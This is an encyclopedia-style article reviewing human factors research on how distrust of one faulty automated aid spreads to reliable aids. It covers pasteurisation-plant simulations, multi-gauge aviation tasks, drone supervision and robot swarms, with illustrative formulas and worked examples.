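# System-wide trust and trust contagion across multiple automated aids

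## Trust in one aid and trust in a system of aids

System-wide trust occurs when someone who uses several automated aids lets one aid's record affect their trust in the others. An automated aid is a device or program that detects, diagnoses, advises or acts on a person's behalf, such as an autopilot, a monitor that warns of falling oil pressure, or software that picks out targets in a drone's video. Cockpits, control rooms and family cars now hold many such aids, and some work better than others. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have tested whether people judge each aid on its own record, with conflicting results.

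In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) had participants monitor eight gauges for system failures, each with an aid that gave recommendations. Seven aids were always right, and the eighth was right 70% of the time. Distrust of the eighth aid spread to the other seven, and participants depended on them less.

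### Trust and the behaviour that follows it

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later studies of multiple aids draw on, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is only one influence on behaviour. In the review's framework, taken from social psychology, beliefs about an aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not switch it on because there is no time to set it up, or may trust it moderately but keep manual control because they trust their own skill more.

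It helps to distinguish trust in an aid from dependence, which is behaviour that follows the aid. Some experiments on multiple aids measure dependence and others collect ratings of trust, which may partly explain why their results disagree.

Dependence on a warning system takes two forms, which Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alarm. Reliance is refraining from action, or from checking, when the aid is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" for all dependence on automation, a broader sense that would blur the distinction.)

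Warning aids err in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm with no fault behind it, and a miss is a fault with no alarm. An aid's reliability is the share of events it handles correctly, which counts both errors alike, so two aids with the same reliability can behave quite differently. Suppose that 50 out of 100 readings contain a fault, and that an aid handles 70 of the 100 correctly. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid sounds 80 times, 50 of those alarms (62.5%) are genuine, and there is never a fault when it is silent. If all 30 errors are misses, every alarm is genuine, but 30 of the 80 silent readings contain a fault. A sensible operator would comply less with the first aid (be less ready to act on its alarms) and rely less on the second (be less ready to assume that silence means no fault).

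The faulty aid in the eight-gauge experiment produced either false alarms or misses. Tunstall and colleagues found that both kinds of error spread distrust to the perfect aids, and that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. The arithmetic above cannot explain that result, because the perfect aids never gave a false alarm or missed a problem. Participants depended on them less because of something on another gauge.

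### When trust fits the aid

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which often doesn't mean more trust. One way they describe the fit between trust and automation is calibration, or how closely trust matches what the automation can do. People who trust automation beyond its capability tend to use it where it will fail them (misuse), while people who trust it too little tend to reject it when it would have helped (disuse).

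Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of an aid's capability. If an aid's reliability falls from 100% to 70% but the operator's trust falls only from 95 to 90 on a 100-point scale, resolution is poor because a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust.

Functional specificity is how far trust distinguishes between the parts, functions or modes of a system. A driver with high functional specificity can trust a car's lane-keeping and distrust its cruise control. With low functional specificity, trust reflects the capability of the entire system. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment and between situations. Lee and See describe earlier modelling in which a fault has its largest effect on trust immediately, and the rest of the effect decays exponentially. The time constant of that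 decay, which sets how fast trust changes, corresponds to temporal specificity.

An operator's trust in a system can be well calibrated even when its functional specificity is poor. In the eight-gauge task, the aids were right 96.25% of the time on average, assuming each handled the same number of events. Someone who trusted every aid to exactly that degree would have perfectly calibrated trust in the system, but would trust seven aids slightly too little and the eighth far too much. A questionnaire that covered only trust in "the system" would not detect these errors.

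Lee and See cite evidence that trust drops quickly once reliability falls below some threshold. Estimates of that threshold range from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See conclude that no single figure applies in every case. Trust also depends on the timing and consequences of failures and on the operator's expectations. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large constant error, because operators can learn to work around the constant error.

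### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, predictability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it operates, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether the operator is using it as the designer intended. These bases correspond closely to ability, integrity and benevolence in research on trust between people.

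Performance information is about a particular task, so sixty correct warnings about oil pressure are good evidence about oil-pressure warnings but no direct evidence about fuel warnings. Process and purpose concern the agent as a whole. When trust is based on process, Lee and See write, "trust is in the agent and not in the specific actions". Someone who trusts an aid because its method seems sound, or because its makers seem competent and well-meaning, also has reason to trust whatever else the method does or the makers build. This trust can extend to a task on which the person has seen no results.

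Observed performance in one aid can also change trust in another, because people draw inferences from one basis of trust to another. Lee and See describe people inferring the process behind an aid from its performance, and using their understanding of the process to judge what performance to expect. For example, an operator hears the oil-pressure aid give a false alarm and concludes that its way of detecting faults is crude. The fuel aid looks the same and came from the same supplier, so the operator assumes it detects faults in the same way and expects false alarms about fuel, although there have been none. A run of correct warnings could similarly raise trust in an untested aid.

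Trust can also spread more directly between aids that belong to the same category. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession, and Lee and See suggest that people may judge automation by its category too. They add that this kind of trust is fragile, since an abnormal event can remove the assurance that the category gave. Eight aids of the same make, doing the same job at neighbouring gauges, form an obvious category, and one unreliable aid is enough to put the whole category in doubt.

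If several aids share a sensor or a piece of software, a fault in one is evidence about the rest, so it can be reasonable to trust them all less. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe another case in which a general loss of trust could be useful. In a processing plant that is safe only while all its subsystems work, the operator perhaps ought to stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. Inferring the reliability of one aid from another is misleading when their faults are independent, as they were in the eight-gauge experiment.

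New users have little basis for knowing which situation they are in. Lee and See point out that users may at first have little performance history to go on but a clear statement of the automation's purpose, so trust can depend initially on purpose and only later on performance. Trust in one aid probably affects trust in the others most at this early stage, when users have seen little of how each one performs.

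### Two strategies and three patterns

The usual terms for how people trust several aids, component-specific trust and system-wide trust, come from Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. When trust is component-specific, a person's trust in each aid depends only on that aid's own record, whereas system-wide trust also depends on the record of other aids in the same system. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses some trust in the car's other automation, such as collision warning and lane-keeping.

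Trust is component-specific only if the aids have no influence on one another. Lopez and colleagues count any amount of contamination between components as system-wide trust, a broad label that covers at least three patterns.

One possibility is merging, in which a person combines their experience of all the aids into a single level of trust and applies it to each aid. Keller and Rice interpreted their data this way. If merging is complete, the person trusts the good aid and the bad aid equally.

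Contagion, also called "pull-down", is a loss of trust in a reliable aid caused by another aid's failures. Lopez and colleagues describe this loss as smaller than the loss of trust in the unreliable aid. In partial contagion, the person still tells the aids apart and trusts the failing one least, but also trusts the reliable ones less than before.

A failing aid can also have the opposite influence, called a contrast effect, in which it makes the reliable aid beside it look better and so raises trust in that aid. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people work with two aids at a time and found that both the direction and the size of the influence depended on whether people believed the aids were two humans, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. Stimuli that carry no record of performance can also shift trust. In *Impact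 of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, Rice, Trafimow and colleagues showed participants positive or negative images, which changed how much they then trusted others, in both their ratings and their behaviour.

Published definitions sometimes conflate merging and contagion. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) explain system-wide trust as judging an aid's reliability by the system as a whole, then restate it as a loss of trust in the other aids when one is unreliable. The restatement omits that if people judged every aid by the whole system, they would also trust an unreliable aid more when the others were reliable.

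### What averaging can and cannot explain

A small formula shows how much turns on this. It is an invented illustration, taken from none of the studies, and it treats trust as if it were on the same percentage scale as reliability:

trust in aid *i* = (1 − *w*) × its own reliability + *w* × the system average

The weight *w* is the share of the judgement that the operator bases on the system. At *w* = 0 trust is component-specific, and at *w* = 1 the operator judges the aids only as a single system.

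| Weight *w* | Two aids: trust in the 100% aid | Two aids: trust in the 70% aid | Eight aids: trust in each 100% aid | Eight aids: trust in the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 98.1 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 96.25 | 96.25 |

Averaging redistributes trust between aids without changing the total. With two aids and *w* = 0.5, trust in the good aid falls by 7.5 points and trust in the bad aid rises by 7.5. Contagion in this model therefore always comes with upward spread, in which one aid's success raises trust in another. An experimenter who measured only trust in the good aid would see it drop to 92.5 and could not tell half-complete merging from a contagion that left trust in the bad aid at 70 or lowered it. A negative weight produces contrast. For aids at 90% and 70%, *w* = −0.5 would put trust at 95 in the better aid and 65 in the worse.

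The effect of merging also depends on the number of aids. Rice and colleagues note that in a study with two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. In a system of eight, with one aid 70% reliable and seven 100% reliable, the average is 96.25%, so even complete merging would lower trust in each reliable aid by only 3.75 points. If trust in those seven falls by 15 or 20 points, averaging alone cannot explain the drop.

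Operators may instead give the failing aid more than an equal share of the weight. If it counted for as much as the other seven together, the value for the system would be 85%. Research on single aids makes this plausible. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews earlier findings that failures change trust much more strongly than successes do, and Lee and See report that trust tends to follow the worst behaviour of an automated system. Trust could also drop sharply because the operator infers that the aids share a defect, as in the guess about the fuel aid, without averaging anything.

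To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to measure trust in both the failing aid and the good one, with a baseline for each. Ross used such a design in the largest experiment of the dissertation, which analysed data from 329 people. Participants watched two video feeds from a simulated search of an office building and looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and explosive devices, with an aid advising on each feed. Either both aids were right 75% of the time, both were right 95% of the time, or one was right 75% of the time and the other 95%. In a pilot experiment, people without an aid had scored about 82%, so the weaker aid was worse than an unaided person and the stronger one was better. If contagion occurred, people would trust a 95% aid less when it was paired with a 75% aid than with another 95% aid. If trust spread upward, they would trust a 75% aid more when it was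 paired with a 95% aid than with another 75% aid.

People can learn how far to trust an AI system on tasks whose results they can check quickly and easily, such as calculations or code that must pass tests. Will this experience change how far they trust the same system on medicine, policy or strategy, where they often cannot check the answer? If so, will its successes affect that trust as readily as its failures?

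## Process-control simulations: trust that stayed with the faulty part

Early experiments on trust in several automated aids had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the experimenters could make one part fail while the others worked. In the best-known result, distrust of a faulty component did not spread to an independent one, whereas in the eight-gauge task it spread to all seven reliable aids. The pasteurisation result comes from a small number of operators, and its meaning depends on what the experimenters counted as a component.

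### The plant

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the plant, which Lee rebuilt for a replication. Raw milk enters a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, because an empty vat shuts the plant down.

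In automatic mode, the pump's controller matches the pump rate to the flow of milk into the plant, while in manual mode the operator types in a target rate. Because the parts are connected, an attentive operator can trace an error through its consequences. For example, a pump that runs too fast drains the vat, and the milk spends less time in the heater, so more of it reaches the valve too cool.

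### How long a fault lowers trust

In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray used a version of the plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could switch between manual and automatic control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

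Lee and Moray described these movements with a time-series model, which predicts trust on each trial partly from trust on the trial before. A simple equation with the same ingredients is:

trust now = constant + *a* × trust on the last trial + *b* × the plant's output − *c* × fault

The fault term is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. The weight *a* sets how much trust on one trial depends on trust on the trial before. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale. If nothing else changes, trust is still 14 points lower on the next trial, 9.8 points lower on the one after that, and 3.4 points lower five trials after the fault. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports this kind of lag in the first of four experiments on the plant. The effects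 of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

The output term could be a route for contagion. Every subsystem contributes to the plant's output, so if operators judged each controller partly by that output, a failing pump would lower trust in the heater's controller even if nobody suspected the heater. To test system-wide trust fully, researchers would need to fit a separate equation to trust in each controller and check whether pump faults lower trust in the heater's controller after accounting for output. A curve showing how trust responds to pump faults is not enough to determine this.

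### From trust to the choice of control

Operators who distrust a controller still have to decide whether they would do better themselves. In the second of John Lee's experiments, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence (operators' confidence in their own manual control) and a bias for each individual explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. A third experiment replicated this result under different fault conditions and found that the individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

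Those percentages show how well the whole model fits, so they overstate what trust alone explains. A person who likes automation in general may leave all three controllers on automatic regardless of their records, and the model counts that tendency as a success. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, also point out that the earlier time-series and regression models of trust were mainly statistical fits to data. They built a model from a psychological theory of decision-making instead. Its central equation describes an operator's preference for automatic over manual control:

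preference now = (1 − *s*) × last preference + *s* × *d* + random variation

Here *d* is the automation's capability minus the operator's own, and *s* sets how quickly preference moves towards *d*. The operator switches to automatic control when preference rises above a threshold and to manual control when it falls below the matching negative threshold. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

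An example, again with invented numbers, shows the resulting inertia. Let *s* be 0.3 and the thresholds 5 and −5, with no random variation. An operator using the automatic pump starts with a preference of 15. The controller then develops a lasting fault that makes it 10 points worse than manual control. Over the next five trials, preference falls to 7.5, 2.3, −1.4, −4.0 and −5.8, so the operator takes over only on the fifth. If an engineer then repairs the controller and *d* returns to 15, preference takes another three trials to pass the upper threshold.

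This recovery assumes that the operator can see the repair. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose capability is always visible from automation that reveals its capability only while in use. Air traffic controllers can watch how a radar performs even when they do not accept its information, but people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to learn whether it works. In the model, while an automatic controller of the second type is not in use, the operator's belief about it drifts back towards its starting point.

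How operators react to a fault therefore affects what they can learn about the other controllers. An operator who takes over only the faulty pump still sees how the heater's controller performs, but one who takes over the whole plant gets no further evidence that the heater's controller was sound, so experience cannot correct any unwarranted distrust of it.

Whether operators choose manual or automatic control is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that when disturbances impaired manual control, very few operators switched to automatic, and the rest kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators did switch to manual. If an operator runs a subsystem by hand even though its automatic controller works, an experimenter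 cannot tell from that choice alone whether distrust has spread to that controller or the operator prefers manual control.

Operators' attention is another possible measure of trust. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. If distrust of a pump spread to the heater, operators, including those who always ran the pump by hand, should check the heater more often after a pump fault.

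*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in equivalent situations in two process-control experiments. The relationship between trust and task allocation had the same form for both but was weaker for human partners. In the second experiment, operators with a human partner, but not those with automation, also allocated tasks according to how trustworthy they thought their partner would find them. The experiments did not directly test whether a faulty partner damages trust in a sound one. But they suggest that task allocation is a better guide to trust when the partner is automated, since operators are not then concerned with how trustworthy they seem to it.

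### What counted as a component

Muir and Moray tested how far distrust spreads in two experiments published in 1996. Distrust in one function of an automatic component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but it did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same system or to other systems.

The faulty component was the pump, which had two functions, control (delivering the requested flow) and display (reporting its flow accurately). Following the original design, Jieun Lee made each function accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a varying amount. Combining these settings produced nine versions of the plant. On questionnaires, operators rated their trust in the pump's response and in its display separately. The independent component was evidently the three-way valve, because Jieun Lee reports that Muir and Moray found no significant effect for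 it.

The pump's two functions are hard to judge separately. In the replication, the constant errors were 10%, and the default pump rate was 20 litres a second. The table shows what an operator would see at that rate, assuming that 20 litres a second also flow into the main vat.

| Error in the pump | Requested flow | Actual flow | Displayed flow | Level in the main vat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | Steady |
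| Control | 20 | 22 | 22 | Falling |
| Display | 20 | 20 | 22 | Steady |
| Both | 20 | 22 | 24.2 | Falling |

A control error and a display error produce the same reading, 22, and operators can distinguish them only by checking the vat. In interviews after the replication, nine of the twelve operators said they had known there were errors, but they could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors. An operator who cannot tell which function is at fault has good reason to trust both less, so the spread of distrust within the pump may have been reasonable.

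The valve is easier to explain because it does a different job. It sorts milk by temperature, and a pump that moves too much milk is no reason to think the valve sorts wrongly. Lee and See suggest that people may need specific information about each level of an automated system before they can trust its parts to different degrees. Operators had that information for the pump and the valve, but much less for the pump's two functions.

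Muir and Moray found that distrust of one device did not spread to another that differed in kind, position and purpose, so their result does not show how operators would treat two pumps of the same make if one failed. That case would be closer to the eight-gauge task, which used a row of similar aids.

### How much the missing effect can bear

The claim that distrust did not spread beyond the faulty component is based on finding no effect, and small experiments often miss effects that exist. Jieun Lee describes the twelve operators in the replication as an enlarged number, so Muir and Moray had fewer. Lee and See add that when automation changes, some people change their trust substantially and others hardly at all. In a group this small, a few unresponsive people could hide a change among the rest.

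In the replication, a difference in operators' overall trust in the pump had to be at least about 7.7 points out of 100 to be statistically significant, given how much the operators varied. Jieun Lee excluded three operators who let the main vat run empty, leaving nine. Those nine rated their trust at 83.0 when the display was accurate and 74.9 when it had a variable error, a difference that was only just significant. In the averaging example with two aids, half-complete merging lowered trust in the reliable aid by 7.5 points, too little to be significant in this experiment.

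Muir and Moray's experiments may have been more sensitive, since they detected spread within the pump. But if contagion between components is weaker than the loss of trust in the faulty part, as Lopez and colleagues describe, Muir and Moray's sample could have been large enough to show the spread within the pump but too small to show a weaker spread to the valve. Their result is good evidence that operators did not treat the pump and valve as a single unit, but much weaker evidence that there was no contagion at all.

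The replication did not clearly reproduce the spread within the pump either. Averaged over the three control settings, a variable display error lowered trust in the display by 3.9 points and trust in the pump's control by 7.0 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Both changes were in the direction that Muir and Moray's finding predicts, and trust fell more in the control, even though the display error did not affect it.

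The entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of the 1996 study and records it as failed. That replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), is the published version of Jieun Lee's experiment. It disagrees with the original mainly about what trust depends on. In Muir and Moray's data, overall trust depended at first on faith that the pump would cope with future situations, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout. The replication did not test whether trust in one component affected trust in another, because Jieun Lee asked only about the pump after the original had found no effect for the valve.

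### Trained operators with a free choice

The pasteurisation studies gave people unusually good conditions for learning about each part separately. Jieun Lee, following Muir and Moray's procedure, required at least eight training sessions and let operators proceed only once they had kept their score above 80% over four runs. The experiment then took nine sessions of four runs each. Operators could switch the pump between manual and automatic control whenever they liked and see the effects of its errors elsewhere in the plant. The long exposure and the freedom to switch may help explain why these results differ from those of the aviation simulations.

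In the replication, three operators ran the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. According to Jieun Lee, operators in Muir and Moray's 1996 study kept the pump on automatic only 11.67% of the time, compared with 63.9% in the replication. The 1996 ratings of the automatic pump therefore came from people who mostly chose not to use it. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust in the automation and its use, which is consistent with operators avoiding what they distrusted. They also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators evidently judged the pump by its own behaviour as well as by the plant's output.

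The simulated plant was much simpler than a real one, and mistakes in it had few consequences. Jieun Lee notes that participants knew they were safe and that their performance would bring no bonus or penalty, whereas professional operators cannot ignore minor errors. Lopez and colleagues note that research on trust in systems with several components has mostly used industrial or military tasks, so it may not apply to consumer products made for untrained users. A driver whose cruise control fails, for example, has usually had no training sessions on how the car's other automation works.

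## Cockpit and drone simulations: distrust that spread to reliable aids

In the pasteurisation plant, operators with long training ran machines that did different jobs. Later simulations of cockpits and drone control stations gave people several aids that did the same job, often while another task also required their attention. In most of these experiments, people trusted or depended on perfectly reliable aids less when another aid made mistakes.

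### Two gauges and a tracking task

Keller and Rice asked 36 people to fly a simulated drone mission by steering to follow a moving target (a pursuit tracking task) while watching two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had an automated aid that gave a diagnosis, which participants could agree with or ignore. Rice and colleagues reported in 2016 that the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

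Keller and Rice concluded that people merged the two aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system. (Later papers usually cite the journal version, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), and date it 2010.)

If people trust two aids equally, that level of trust could lie anywhere between the aids' actual reliabilities. For example, one aid might be perfect and the other right 75% of the time. If people average the two, they treat both as 87.5% reliable, so trust in the perfect aid falls by 12.5 percentage points and trust in the weaker one rises by 12.5. If they judge both by the less reliable aid, they treat both as 75% reliable, and trust in the weaker aid doesn't change. Keller and Rice's description fits averaging better, which implies that trust in the weaker aid rose. An experimenter could test this with pairings like Ross's.

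A high rate of agreement with the weaker aid would not be enough to show that operators trust it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. Someone busy tracking a target has little attention left for checking gauges, and agreeing with the aid takes the least effort. An operator could therefore treat two aids alike because they are too busy to tell them apart, even if they would judge the aids differently with more time.

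Perfect aids also make it hard to detect a contrast effect, in which a good aid gains trust by comparison with a faulty one. If people already accept nearly everything the perfect aid recommends, adding a faulty aid can lower their rate of agreement, which would show contagion, but can barely raise it.

### From two gauges to eight

Rice and colleagues acknowledge that the two-gauge experiment had a small sample from a single university and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) reduced that share by using four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also removed the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of giving false alarms. The faulty aid still affected how people treated the perfect ones, so contagion does not require the heavy workload of tracking a target while watching gauges.

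*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall when they were given feedback and information about the aids, but how often they agreed with the aids still showed a largely system-wide strategy.

Information that makes people more willing to accept recommendations in general can raise their scores, even if they never learn which aid is faulty. With one aid 70% reliable and three 100% reliable, someone who accepted every recommendation would be right 92.5% of the time. Identifying the faulty aid could add at most another 7.5 points.

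The result also weakens the case that system-wide trust is a sensible response to ignorance. Someone who has seen only a few readings from each aid has good reason to pool them, especially if the aids look alike. That reason loses force quickly once people can check the results. An aid that is right 70% of the time has a 2.8% chance of getting ten readings in a row right, so ten checked readings are strong evidence of whether an aid is perfect or 70% reliable. For an aid that is right 85% of the time, like one of Keller and Rice's, it takes 22 readings for the chance to fall that low. People with feedback could have gathered this evidence, although keeping a separate tally for each of four gauges takes some effort.

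*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) doubled the number of gauges again and used a larger sample. One aid was either perfect, like the others, or 70% reliable. According to Rice and colleagues, people still treated the aids as a group. The related conference paper by Tunstall and colleagues describes the faulty aid as the first of the eight. If it kept that position throughout, distrust spread even though participants could easily remember which aid to doubt.

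The table shows how trust would change in each design if people merged the aids' records completely (*w* = 1 in the averaging formula). The first row assumes a pairing of the best and worst aids that Keller and Rice used.

| Design | Average reliability | Change for each perfect aid | Change for the faulty aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gauges, 100% and 75% | 87.5% | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| Four gauges, three at 100% and one at 70% | 92.5% | −7.5 | +22.5 |
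| Eight gauges, seven at 100% and one at 70% | 96.25% | −3.75 | +26.25 |

As the number of perfect aids grows, averaging predicts a larger gain for the faulty aid. With eight gauges, that gain is seven times the loss for each perfect aid. Averaging should therefore be easiest to detect in the faulty aid, but Tunstall and colleagues' conclusion is about the seven perfect ones. Contagion to those seven is poor evidence for averaging unless agreement with the faulty one also rose.

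Averaging does not easily explain even the loss. Suppose a participant believes that all eight aids are 96.25% reliable. Unless they can read the gauges more accurately than that without help, they would do best to accept every recommendation, as they would if the aids were perfect. Their trust would fall by 3.75 points, but they would agree with the aids as often as before. Agreement would drop only if people rejected recommendations as often as they expected errors, about four times in every hundred, or distrusted the perfect aids more than the average warrants. The second seems more likely, because failures change trust in a single aid much more than successes do.

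Comparing the three designs might show whether simple averaging explains the contagion. If contagion stays the same size as the number of perfect aids goes up, simple averaging must be wrong. Rice and colleagues write that operators grouped the aids "regardless of the number", which suggests that it is wrong. But the experiments also differed in the type of error, the reliability of the worst aid and whether people had a second task. A cleaner test would change only the number of gauges.

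Even mild contagion causes many mistakes when most of the aids are perfect, because rejecting a perfect aid's recommendation is always a mistake. Suppose each of the eight aids makes 100 recommendations. An operator who rejects 5% of those from the seven perfect aids makes 35 mistakes, more than the 30 that would come from following every recommendation of the faulty aid.

### Why false alarms spread further than misses

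In the eight-gauge task, false alarms reduced both compliance with and reliance on the reliable aids more than misses did. Earlier research on single aids had similarly found that false alarms lowered both, while misses mainly lowered reliance.

Pooling the aids' records would not produce this pattern. Suppose again that each aid handles 100 readings, 50 of which contain a fault, and that the faulty aid makes 30 errors. If all 30 are false alarms, the eight aids together sound 430 alarms, of which 400 (93%) are genuine, and no silent reading contains a fault. If all 30 are misses, every alarm is genuine, and 400 of the 430 silent readings (93%) are free of faults. An operator who pooled the alarms and pooled the silences would comply slightly less in the first case and rely less by the same amount in the second. Participants also relied less because of false alarms, which such an operator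 would have no reason to do.

False alarms may do more damage because they are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts people, who then look at the gauge and find nothing wrong. A miss gives no alert, so someone who was not watching the gauge may never learn of it. Noticeable errors could also lower people's general opinion of the aids, and so reduce both compliance and reliance. Experimenters could test this by making misses as noticeable as false alarms, for example with a signal after each one. If false alarms then spread no more distrust than misses, visibility would be the cause of the original difference. Misses can spread some distrust, since the faulty aid in Rice and Geels's experiment made no other kind of error.

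The mix of errors in these tasks differs from that in a working cockpit. An aid can miss a fault only when one occurs, so if it is right on 70% of all readings and every error is a miss, at least 30% of the readings must contain a fault. Real equipment fails far less often, and when faults are rare, even an accurate aid can give mostly false alarms. If one reading in 1,000 contains a fault, an aid that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of normal readings is right 99% of the time, yet it gives about ten false alarms for each genuine one. Operators of real warning systems therefore probably encounter false alarms, the more contagious kind of error, more often than misses.

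### Supervising several drones

Reading a gauge is a narrow task, and a row of gauges makes it easy to treat the aids as one system. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, looked for the same effect in a more realistic setting. Participants supervised four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants could accept a classification or verify it by examining the image.

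When one drone was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they made more mistakes, verified classifications more often and spent longer on the images. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, even though those drones were right every time.

The ratings are the clearest sign of contagion. Some of the extra checking was sensible because one drone was making mistakes, and believing that drone could explain some of the lost accuracy. Only checks on the three perfect drones count as contagion in behaviour. Still, Walliser and colleagues measured attitudes and behaviour in the same experiment, and both changed as system-wide trust predicts. The evidence for contagion therefore does not depend only on agreement rates, which are hard to interpret when people are busy.

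Needless checking of reliable drones also leaves less time to check the faulty one. Suppose that four drones each classify ten targets, that one drone gets four wrong while the others make no errors, and that the operator has time to verify 20 of the 40 classifications. An operator who checks the faulty drone first catches all four errors and has ten checks left over. One who divides the checks evenly uses 15 of them on the accurate drones and catches only two errors on average.

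In a master's thesis by Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones on their way to goal locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable, and the other was 60% or 90% reliable, with errors that were mainly false alarms or mainly misses. The low-reliability drone reduced participants' trust in the perfect drone and their use of it.

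If people merged their trust in the two drones completely, they would treat both as 80% reliable when the weaker drone was 60% reliable, and as 95% reliable when it was 90% reliable. Trust in the perfect drone would then differ by 15 points, although its own record was identical. If people judged the pair by its worse member, the difference would be 30 points. Both accounts predict the direction that Jackson found, so distinguishing them requires the size of the drop and the level of trust in the weaker drone. Comparing a 60% partner with a 90% partner also doesn't show whether the 90% drone's occasional errors reduce trust in the perfect drone. Testing that requires a baseline in which both drones are perfect.

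Earlier research had partly addressed multitasking and the type of error, which Jackson presents as gaps. Keller and Rice's participants tracked a target while they watched the gauges, and Tunstall and colleagues compared false alarms with misses. The thesis is more useful as a check by a different laboratory. Its supervisor, Yusuke Yamani, also worked on the replication of the pasteurisation experiment.

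### When the members of a system depend on each other

The gauges were independent of one another, as were the drones, so a fault in one was no evidence about the others. In a robot swarm, by contrast, each robot follows simple rules for moving in relation to its nearest neighbours, and the group can search an area or form a shape without a central plan. A fault in some robots can therefore change how healthy ones behave, so people may be right to distrust the healthy ones too.

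Capiola and colleagues first studied this in 2020 by showing people recordings of robot swarms that searched for targets after some robots had degraded. People were more willing to rely on a swarm in a future search when fewer of its robots had degraded. However, the viewers could not intervene, and their pay did not depend on how the swarm performed.

In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions, and Reliance Behaviors*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) changed both conditions. Twenty-three people worked with swarms of 256 simulated robots in six three-minute trials. One minute into each trial, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded. The participant could then change the swarm's heading once, at any time, and earned ten cents for each target the swarm found. The researchers treated a longer wait before intervening as a sign that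 more trust remained.

With 50% of the robots degraded instead of 5%, ratings of trustworthiness fell from 3.67 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, intentions to rely on the swarm fell from 3.60 to 3.22, and the average wait before steering fell from 33 seconds to 14. None of these effects was statistically significant, and the values at intermediate levels of degradation did not fall steadily. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculated that the experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects that explained at least 5% of the variance. The effects they observed explained 3% or 4%, so their result is too imprecise to overturn the earlier one.

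People who rated a swarm as more trustworthy also reported stronger intentions to rely on it (a correlation of 0.35), but neither answer was related to how long they waited before steering. This leaves doubt about how to measure trust in a swarm. The wait may have been a poor measure, since someone who trusts a swarm may still see a better direction for it. Or people's stated intentions may be a poor predictor of what they do once they have control.

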